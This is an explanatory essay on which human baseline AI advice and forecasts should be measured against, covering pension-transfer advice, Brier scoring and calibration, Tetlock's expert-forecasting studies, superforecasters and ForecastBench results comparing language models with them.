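# Which human baseline should AI advice be judged against?

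## What does it mean to judge AI advice against human experts?

A human baseline is a level of human performance that researchers compare an AI system against. Any claim that a system "forecasts as well as a professional" or "matches a financial adviser" relies on one. The comparison is easy for a chess program, which can play people and win or lose, but harder for advice. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for forecasts and for help with money and their private lives. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. Many of the questions have no answer key, and the professionals who would otherwise handle them vary a great deal. The baseline can be the average adviser, a top forecaster, a simple rule or no advice at all, and an answer that looks good beside one may look poor beside another.

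Pension advice shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Alecta, a Swedish pension company, surveyed 1,093 people who had moved an occupational pension to or from it (*Flyttrapport 2026*, 2026). Of those who had moved a pension to Alecta, 11% had used ChatGPT to compare their options. Suppose a 52-year-old British factory worker does something similar. She has a defined benefit pension, which guarantees her an income for life, and she could exchange it for a defined contribution pension, a pot of investments that may grow faster but may also run out. She asks a chatbot whether to switch, and it tells her to keep the pension she has.

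The obvious comparison is with a financial adviser, whom she would have to see before moving anyway. British law requires regulated advice before anyone transfers a defined benefit pension worth more than £30,000, according to *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. One can also compare the reply with a simple rule from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates advisers and tells them to assume that in most cases a transfer will not suit the client. Anyone can follow that rule for free, so a chatbot that always answers "stay" adds nothing to it.

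Doing nothing is a separate baseline, though it usually leads to the same outcome as the rule. The British Steel Pension Scheme in 2017 was an exception. The employer, Tata Steel, was separating itself from the scheme, and members who made no choice stayed in a fund that was moving into the Pension Protection Fund, a safety net that typically pays somewhat reduced benefits. Another baseline is the best possible answer, which is what a disinterested expert would recommend after learning about the worker's health, savings, family and tolerance for risk. That answer isn't recorded anywhere, so someone has to work it out, and experts may disagree about it.

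### Three meanings of accuracy

If the worker later wonders whether the chatbot was "accurate", she could mean any of three things. Forecast accuracy is whether a prediction came true. Soundness is whether a recommendation was right given what the adviser knew or could have found out at the time. Benefit is whether the person ended up better off than she would have been without the advice.

The British Steel pension case shows on a large scale that advice can be unsound without leaving the client with a calculable loss. From April 2017, 7,834 members took £2.8 billion out of the scheme, about 95% of them after advice from a regulated firm. The FCA later reviewed that advice and judged it unsuitable in 47% of cases, according to the National Audit Office. (The FCA has since put the figure at 46%.) Suitability, the regulator's version of soundness, requires advice to fit the client's aims,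 means and tolerance for risk. In 70.1% of the cases that counted as unsuitable under the FCA's compensation scheme, the client was due no compensation, according to *The BSPS saga* (O'Malley, 2024).

The reason was the price of annuities. Compensation was the sum a client would need to add to the new pot to buy an annuity (an income for life) similar to the pension they had given up. Annuities became cheaper after 2022, so the compensation due shrank, and for many people it fell to zero. Members who received compensation before the scheme opened got over £60,000 on average, according to figures in Pensions Age's *Former BSPS members left 'disappointed' as FCA redress scheme pays out £8.7m*. More than 1,700 people whose cases came up later got nothing, although the advice they received had failed the same suitability test, and much of that difference came from the date of the valuation.

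Sound advice can also end badly, and people tend to forget this when they judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a description of a man of 55 with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor went ahead. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, found the effect again. Baron and Hershey pointed out that outcomes are still useful evidence, because they can hint at what the decision maker knew and because a long run of similar cases reveals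 the true odds. But whether a handful of users did well or badly after asking a chatbot is very weak evidence of how good its advice was.

Each meaning must be measured differently. Forecast accuracy is the easiest to measure, because we can check whether it rained without judging what the forecaster should have known. Measuring soundness requires a benchmark and someone to apply it. The FCA's reviewers had detailed rules on suitability, but in a further 32% of British Steel transfers they still could not tell whether the advice had been suitable.

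Benefit is even harder to judge, because it requires a comparison with something that never happened. To compensate a steelworker, the FCA had to estimate the retirement he would have had if he had stayed in his pension scheme. In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner, who investigates complaints against the regulator, described any such remedy as a "best guess". For a group of people, a randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot, an adviser or neither, and later compare how the groups have fared.

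Assigning people by lot matters because those who choose to consult a chatbot may already differ from everyone else. In Alecta's survey, 11% of those moving in had used ChatGPT, compared with 2% of those moving out. Those moving in were also much more likely to have handled the whole transfer themselves (58% against 24%). If the people who ask ChatGPT are also the ones who read the small print, a simple comparison of users with non-users would attribute the effects of their diligence to the chatbot.

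Meteorologists have long distinguished a forecast's accuracy from its benefit, which Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called quality and value. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use. Conversely, a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the wrong places may score badly but still help a human forecaster anticipate the type of weather that afternoon.

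### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of forecast accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could sometimes improve their marks by predicting something other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score that removes this incentive. If a forecaster gave an event probability *p*, the score for that forecast is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average over all the forecasts, and lower is better.

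A forecast of 80% therefore scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so that score is often used as the baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Someone who always says 80% beats that baseline on average only if the event happens more than 65% of the time, so an overconfident forecaster can score worse than one who always says 50%.

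The table shows what different forecasts earn when the true chance of the event is 80%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Forecasters get the lowest average penalty when they report the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes 80%, saying 100% to sound decisive does no better over time than hedging down to 60%.

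Brier's version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those used here. Some later work keeps his scale, so readers comparing scores across papers have to check which one each paper uses. In Brier's example, a set of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the one used here. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell wet days from dry ones and said 30% each time would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here.

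That unskilled forecaster would still have been perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence would have matched the results. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the usual definition: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% probability, about 30% happen in the long run. Dawid also noted that anyone who knows how often it rains can stay calibrated by announcing that figure every morning.

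In a hypothetical town where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another says 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains on 90% of the high-forecast days and 10% of the low-forecast days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, and only the second helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

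Calibration can favour the less useful forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a papal election among 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each man a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster's calibration looks poor on such a small set, because 20% of the men given a 10% chance became pope. Yet the informed forecaster has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better. The Brier score rewards the informed forecaster because it combines calibration with sharpness, the information that the forecasts carry, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes. So a report of a chatbot's good calibration doesn't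 rule out that the chatbot knows very little.

### Relative and absolute standards

Scoring AI advice doesn't show whether it is good enough until someone decides what counts as a pass. AI advice meets a relative standard if it is at least as good as a stated baseline. Weather services have used relative standards for decades. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972) describes the usual method as comparing forecasts with the average weather for the season, with the assumption that present conditions will persist, or with another office's forecasts. An absolute standard is a fixed requirement that doesn't depend on how well people do. For example, British law gives a pension provider up to six months to complete a transfer, according to Which?'s *Why are pension transfers still so painful?*, and that limit applies even if every other provider is slower.

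A contest can judge forecasters against both fixed targets and each other. When IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011, it set target Brier scores for each year and also had research teams compete. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that an elite group of forecasters beat the fourth year's targets in the second year and also beat all the other teams. The people who set the targets had thought they were demanding. Fixed targets are often based on a guess about what people can do.

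Relative standards go wrong where the experts are poor, and British Steel is a clear example. A chatbot that only had to do no worse than the steelworkers' advisers could give unsuitable advice to 45 people in every 100 and pass. Most of those advisers had a bad incentive because they were paid only if the client left the scheme, and the FCA estimates that 79% of the members who took advice did leave. The same chatbot would fail badly against the wider market for such transfers, where the National Audit Office puts the rate of unsuitable advice at 17%. In other kinds of financial advice, the FCA had found only 4% unsuitable. The result therefore depends on which advisers are chosen for the comparison, and that choice needs its own justification.

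The simple rule would have been harder to beat than the local advisers. A chatbot that told every one of these members not to transfer would have avoided all the unsuitable transfers. Its mistakes would have been among the remaining cases, and reviewers could confirm only about a fifth of the transfers as suitable.

An absolute standard can also fail because nobody can meet it. If a client requires a Brier score of 0.20 or lower on questions as unpredictable as coin tosses, even a forecaster who makes no mistakes will fail, because the best forecast is 50% every time, which averages 0.25. If the same client asks about rare events, each with a 5% chance, a forecaster who always says 5% will average 0.0475 and pass without being able to tell one case from another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the expected score as *b*(1 − *b*) for a forecaster who always says *b*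 when events happen with frequency *b*. A fixed target Brier score is therefore meaningless unless we know how hard the questions are.

The same problem can arise with advice. Suppose a regulator sets a 5% limit on unsuitable recommendations about pension transfers, in a market where human advisers get 17% wrong and a new chatbot gets 8% wrong. The chatbot exceeds the limit. If the regulator enforces it only against chatbots, a worker with a defined benefit pension goes back to a human adviser, who is about twice as likely to give her unsuitable advice.

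## How accurate are expert forecasters and pundits?

To compare AI forecasts with human ones, we need a record of how well people forecast, and most organisations that pay for forecasts don't keep one. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe how the economist Kenneth Arrow, working as a statistician during the Second World War, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned against using them. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, wrote that the US intelligence community did not systematically check how accurate its estimates were. Most of what we know comes from a few researchers who measured forecasters' accuracy themselves.

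### Expert Political Judgment

Starting in the mid-1980s, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, spent almost 20 years collecting and scoring forecasts from 284 people whose work involved some prediction, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to the review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

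A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's economy growing by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more. The expert divided ten points among the outcomes by how likely each seemed. Gardner and Tetlock put the total at about 28,000 predictions, although some accounts give 82,361. The larger number probably counts each probability separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

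Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. He then compared the scores with several baselines. The lowest was random guessing, which he pictured as a dart-throwing chimpanzee that gives each outcome a 33% chance. The average expert did only slightly better. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a result that popular accounts of the book rarely mention.

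In Tetlock's study, specialists were about as accurate as educated professionals from other fields, whom he called dilettantes. Gardner and Tetlock concluded that more political knowledge stops improving accuracy at roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine. A simple rule, predicting more of the same, slightly beat the average expert, and formal statistical models beat everyone. One reason is that people expected too much change. LeCompte notes in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* that specialists made this mistake more than dilettantes did.

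The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio programme, that when they were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. On events of this kind, a forecaster who says 90% gets an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Someone who says 50% every time gets the same score, and saying 70% would have scored 0.21. These experts did know something about which events were likely, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit to their score.

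Some experts did better than others because of how they thought, not because of their politics, qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock described two styles of thinking, using labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea everywhere, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and doubt all of them a little. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much.

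Part of the difference between foxes and hedgehogs was how much they changed their minds when events proved them wrong. Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a forecaster should update after seeing the outcome. When events proved them wrong, foxes made 59% of that update and hedgehogs 19%. When events proved them right, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

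Open-mindedness also had a drawback. Tetlock asked some experts to consider many ways Canada might break up or stay together, and to give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes, because each story seemed plausible once the experts had imagined it. When the foxes then had to adjust their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

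Averaged together, the hedgehogs' forecasts were about as accurate as the average fox forecast and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because one person's extreme optimism offset another's extreme pessimism. But viewers usually hear one hedgehog at a time. Tetlock found that more overconfident experts tended to be more prominent in the media, and blamed the way programmes choose their guests. Someone who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia makes better television than someone who thinks things will probably stay much as they are. A chatbot that forecasts better than the experts on television has therefore beaten a weak sample of experts.

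### Where expertise helped

People soon took a cruder message from the book than its results supported. Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited it as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly experts had done. They say the study showed that specialists struggled to beat outsiders and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, not that experts were no better than chimps. The correction is fair, but Tetlock had helped to spread the cruder version in his 2011 essay with Gardner, which called the average expert "only a bit better" than the chimpanzee.

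The same article reports on forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders through secession, war or negotiation. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues had picked subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Some countries are plainly more likely than others to build a nuclear weapon within 25 years, whereas nobody can name the American president that far ahead.

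| Questions | Specialists' Brier score | Non-specialists' Brier score | Score for always giving the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly more accurate than the non-specialists. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the non-specialists, so they weren't just giving every country a high probability. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change in each period as its forecast, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, both groups beat that rule but the specialists had no advantage, possibly because a bomb takes years of technical work that specialists know how to recognise, while a border can move after a single war.

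This evidence is thin. Only 15 of the 47 people who answered the nuclear questions counted as specialists, as did nine of the 34 who answered the border questions. They spent about a minute on each country. Only three of the countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depended heavily on a few cases.

Most forecasters also underestimated how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Forecasters who started at 10% or more tended to raise their estimates for later dates by less than this formula implies.

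The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war within ten years. Specialists put it at 5% on average and non-specialists at 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-specialists. A good record on rare disasters may therefore show only that the disaster has not happened yet.

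### Pundits who choose their own predictions

Unlike Tetlock's experts, who had to answer the questions he gave them, pundits can pick predictions that suit them, which should make their task easier. Five Hamilton College students tested this in a course paper, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, 2011). They took predictions by 26 columnists, politicians and officials from a sample of newspaper columns and Sunday talk shows between September 2007 and December 2008, a period that included a presidential election. They rated the wording of each prediction from 1 ("will not happen") to 5 ("will happen"). A pundit gained a point for leaning the right way, lost one for leaning the wrong way and got nothing for a hedge. The economist Paul Krugman scored highest, with 15 of 17 predictions right.

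Six of the 26 pundits did significantly better than a coin flip and four did significantly worse. The results for the other 16 were inconclusive. The college announced the results under the headline *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study* and gave different counts of nine better, two worse and 14 neither, which add up to only 25.

The headline claimed more than even the paper's own figures support. Several pundits had ten or fewer testable predictions, and with ten predictions a pundit needs at least nine right to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. Someone who is right 70% of the time would get nine or more right in only about 15% of ten-prediction samples. So most of the 16 may or may not have had real skill.

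The significance test also counted every hedge as a failure. A pundit who answered "maybe" all ten times would have been rated significantly worse than a coin, even if "maybe" was the honest answer each time. Partisans scored well if their side won. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, got 11 of 13 predictions right in a year when Democrats swept the elections, largely by predicting success for his own party. Some correct predictions were also very safe, such as the columnist Maureen Dowd's that the United States would keep many troops in Iraq for a long time. A coin is the wrong baseline for that prediction because almost anyone would have got it right.

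*Guru Grades* (2026), by the investment research publisher CXO Advisory, covers 6,582 public forecasts by 68 stock-market commentators, collected from 2005 to 2012. About 47% were right. CXO compared each forecast with the market's normal growth, so if a commentator was optimistic about the next six months and the market rose by only 1%, the forecast counted as wrong, because a normal rise would have been about 4%. CXO acknowledges that grading vague forecasts took judgement and that many commentators repeated themselves from week to week. The 6,582 forecasts therefore contain far fewer independent tests.

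Bailey, Borwein and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, giving more weight to specific forecasts and to longer-range ones. About two-thirds of the commentators then scored below 50%, compared with 61% on CXO's figures. They kept CXO's verdicts on which forecasts were right, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

CXO has since started a new series with a more revealing baseline. By 2 December 2026 it was following 42 commentators, and 42% of the 1,222 predictions it had counted were right. Someone who had said "stocks will go higher" on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time. Of the 21 commentators with enough predictions to earn a grade, only one did better. Most of the failure came from pessimism in a rising market, and the three lowest scorers had almost never predicted a rise. Their scores might improve after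 a crash. Past success has not predicted later success either. Eight of the 21 also appear in the old series, and the three of them who scored above 50% there are all below 50% in the new one.

### Superforecasters

The commentators' good records did not last, as we would expect if they were due to luck. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, found people who kept forecasting well. It was one of five research teams in the IARPA tournament. Volunteers gave probabilities on more than 200 questions that the intelligence agencies had chosen, on topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe, and could update their answers as news came in.

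Each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them in teams of 12. According to Tetlock and colleagues' 2014 account of the tournament, the superforecasters' calibration and discrimination then improved. Some experts the project consulted had expected the approach to fail, because anyone who comes top in a large contest has probably been lucky as well as good, and their results should slip back towards the average the following year.

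It's hard to say why the superforecasters did so well, because they had talent, able teammates and a flattering title all at once. The 2014 account doesn't show how well ordinary forecasters would have done with similar teammates and the same title. Researchers who test AI against superforecasters are therefore comparing it with people who were rigorously selected and then worked under good conditions.

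The project's best method beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other research teams by 40%. These figures describe the accuracy of combined forecasts, not of individuals. The control group were untrained volunteers who worked alone. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of the improvement each to recruiting better forecasters, training them against common biases, and having them work in teams or markets. Better statistics added another 35%.

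Much of that statistical gain came from "extremizing", which means pushing the average forecast closer to 0 or 1. Suppose five people each think an event is 70% likely, each based on a different piece of evidence. Anyone who had all five pieces would be more than 70% sure, so the average is too low. If all five had read the same article, there would be no reason to go beyond 70%.

### Did they beat intelligence analysts?

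The project became famous for a different claim, that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, argues that this claim has a weak basis. The claim comes from a study by Goldstein and colleagues that compared the project with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.

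The forecasts that beat the analysts' market by about 30% combined answers from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The method gave more weight to people with good records, then extremized the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein and colleagues picked this method after seeing how it and others had performed, although several alternatives came within 2% of it. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no separate pool of superforecasters.

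In the study's other comparisons, the volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they traded on their own prediction market, and their simple average was notably worse than the analysts' market. Most of the 30% difference therefore seems to have come from a better way of combining opinions. We also don't know whether the analysts were answering questions in their own fields. One commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

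Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared a prediction market with the reports that analysts normally write. They asked five other analysts to turn the reports' wording into probabilities, and concluded that the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that these readers seemed to be adding their own opinions. Readers who forecast badly themselves also found bad forecasts in the reports, and the reports' apparent Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader. When a forecast is worded only as "likely", two people can disagree about how accurate it was.

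Few studies directly compare good forecasters with specialists. According to one review, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally in the best study it found. An unpublished study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. This evidence suggests that skilled amateurs can do about as well as specialists on many questions, but it doesn't show that they are much better.

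### Experts against statistical rules

Simple rules beat Tetlock's experts, and psychologists had found the same pattern decades earlier. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a student will pass or a prisoner will reoffend. A professional can weigh the facts about the person by judgement, or a formula can give each fact a fixed weight worked out from past cases. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula did at least roughly as well as the professional.

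*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined the results of 136 studies comparing professionals' predictions with those made by formulas. Many of the studies involved doctors and psychologists. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the professionals were clearly better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas, and professionals did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

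One reason for this is consistency. A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, but a tired or distracted person may not. A model that only imitates a forecaster's own way of thinking applies that person's method without the lapses, and earlier work cited by Tetlock and colleagues suggests that such a model can outperform the forecaster.

A formula can use only the facts built into it. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict that he will go again this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Professionals too often think they have found such an exception, and overrule the formula when they shouldn't. Formulas also need past cases that resemble the present one. Gardner and Tetlock mention Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose sophisticated models worked well until 1998,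 when the fund collapsed.

A simple rule is therefore a serious baseline for AI advice, and it is often harder to beat than a professional. It is also easy to include, since it can be as short as one sentence. Of the 21 commentators CXO graded, 20 did no better than the rule "stocks will go higher."

### When can we trust an expert's intuition?

Expert intuition can still be good. Chess masters spot strong moves at a glance, and experienced firefighters sometimes sense that a building is about to collapse. The psychologist Gary Klein had spent years studying people like these and admired their judgement, while Daniel Kahneman had spent years documenting errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two examined why they disagreed and found that they had mostly been studying different kinds of work.

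Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that signs the expert can see reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who forecast politics years ahead usually meet neither and will feel confident anyway. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

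Feedback can also mislead. In one story, a doctor in the early twentieth century was proud of a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. The doctor examined each patient's tongue by hand without washing in between, and so gave them the disease, which made each new case look like proof of the gift.

These conditions fit the scores fairly well. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions and soon learn the result, and they are among the best-calibrated professionals studied. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project received scores on their forecasts and were about as well calibrated. Stock-market commentators get plenty of feedback but have few regularities to learn. As the finance professor John Cochrane explained in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, if people could tell that the market would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, and the price would rise until the opportunity was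 gone.

The nuclear specialists look like an exception to Kahneman and Klein's account, since nobody gets prompt feedback on a 25-year forecast. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. Specialists can also reason from what is known about reactors, enrichment and a government's enemies, and this explicit knowledge of causes may help even when they can't learn from practice.

### Did the tournaments ask the right questions?

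The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that Tetlock's questions made experts look worse than they are. The questions were hard, and each came with a short list of sensible answers, which ruled out absurd predictions such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Caplan argues that with more easy questions, the experts would have beaten random guessing by a wide margin.

Caplan is right about the comparison with a chimpanzee guessing at random. How far an expert beats chance depends on who sets the questions, so "barely better than chance" isn't a general measure of expertise. His objection does much less to explain how experts compared with well-read outsiders and with a rule that predicts no change. Both would also correctly predict that Iceland won't build a bomb, so easy questions would help them as much as they help the specialist. A stronger version of the objection, that the harder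 questions are too hard for anyone, is wrong because the superforecasters' success lasted from one year to the next.

Another objection is that forecasting isn't what experts are for. The economist Robin Hanson, also replying to Gardner and Tetlock, argued that audiences mostly want pundits to be clever and impressive, and that managers may prefer not to know a project's true chances. When Hanson tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, they rarely doubted that the forecasts would be cheaper and more accurate, but they usually weren't interested. This explains why so few people track forecasters' accuracy, but it doesn't help someone who has asked for a prediction and intends to rely on it. Tetlock agrees that political experts have other strengths, such as asking good questions and imagining what might happen, but he told Knowledge at Wharton that they often act as if they could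 also forecast.

Cochrane's version is harder to answer. He wrote that economists spend most of their time on conditional forecasts, which predict the effects of an action, such as how much revenue a tax would raise or what a minimum wage would do. An economist can be good at these and still be hopeless at predicting next quarter's unemployment. Cochrane thinks hedgehogs are better at conditional forecasting because a few firm principles keep them from getting lost in detail. His main example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would end in stagnation.

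One famous success proves little, because Cochrane could choose it afterwards from thousands of confident predictions. The Hamilton students found that pundits' conditional predictions were less accurate than their other ones, though the sample of conditional predictions was small. But Cochrane is right that the evidence has a gap. Most advice rests on conditional forecasts, such as how a steelworker's retirement would turn out with and without a pension transfer. The Hamilton students had to discard every prediction whose condition was never met, and Tetlock's main scores also cover only what happened. An expert or a chatbot could therefore have an excellent record in forecasting tournaments and still give poor advice.

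## Do AI systems forecast as well as the best people?

The best purpose-built AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people, at least on questions that get a clear answer within a few months. Ordinary chatbots are further behind. The best people still had a clear lead in mid-2025, so comparisons from then or earlier are out of date. Most of the evidence comes from two organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI systems and its Pro forecasters, whom it pays and selects for their strong records.

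### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, ForecastBench tests AI systems on 500 yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public statistics and records. One example, from Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

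The human scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise on 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a set of its questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. The benchmark uses the median of their forecasts. Newer AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts everyone's Brier score (lower is better) for question difficulty.

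For market questions, the adjustment compares each forecaster with the market price on the same questions. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.10 on hard questions where the market scored 0.12, and another scores 0.06 on easy questions where the market scored 0.04. The first forecaster gets the better adjusted score because only that person beat the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill, using forecasters who answered some of the same questions. If an older AI model answered questions alongside the superforecasters and later alongside a newer AI model, it links the newer model to the superforecasters. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so its comparison with them depended entirely on such links.

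### From a clear gap to likely parity

In autumn 2024, the public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every LLM. A year later it had dropped to 22nd. The superforecasters still led with an adjusted score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters' error was 68% lower than that baseline and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower.

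*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the gap between the best models and superforecasters was 0.017 in January 2026. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity seems to have come slightly earlier than estimated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, the first AI system to do so.

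"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. None is low enough to rule out equal skill, but these tests could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

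The institute said its results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also said that rankings could shift as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied later in July with *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with human performance measured once, two years earlier. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right that the result doesn't show how superforecasters would do today, when many top forecasters use AI themselves.

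The objection does less damage to the narrower claim that AI systems have reached the level superforecasters showed in 2024. An old score is still a usable target if the difficulty adjustment works. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had happened to get a favourable mix of market questions, and correcting for this changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006. But the adjustment assumes that markets are as accurate now as in 2024. If traders have improved, perhaps with the help of AI, newer systems have faced a harder test than the superforecasters did.

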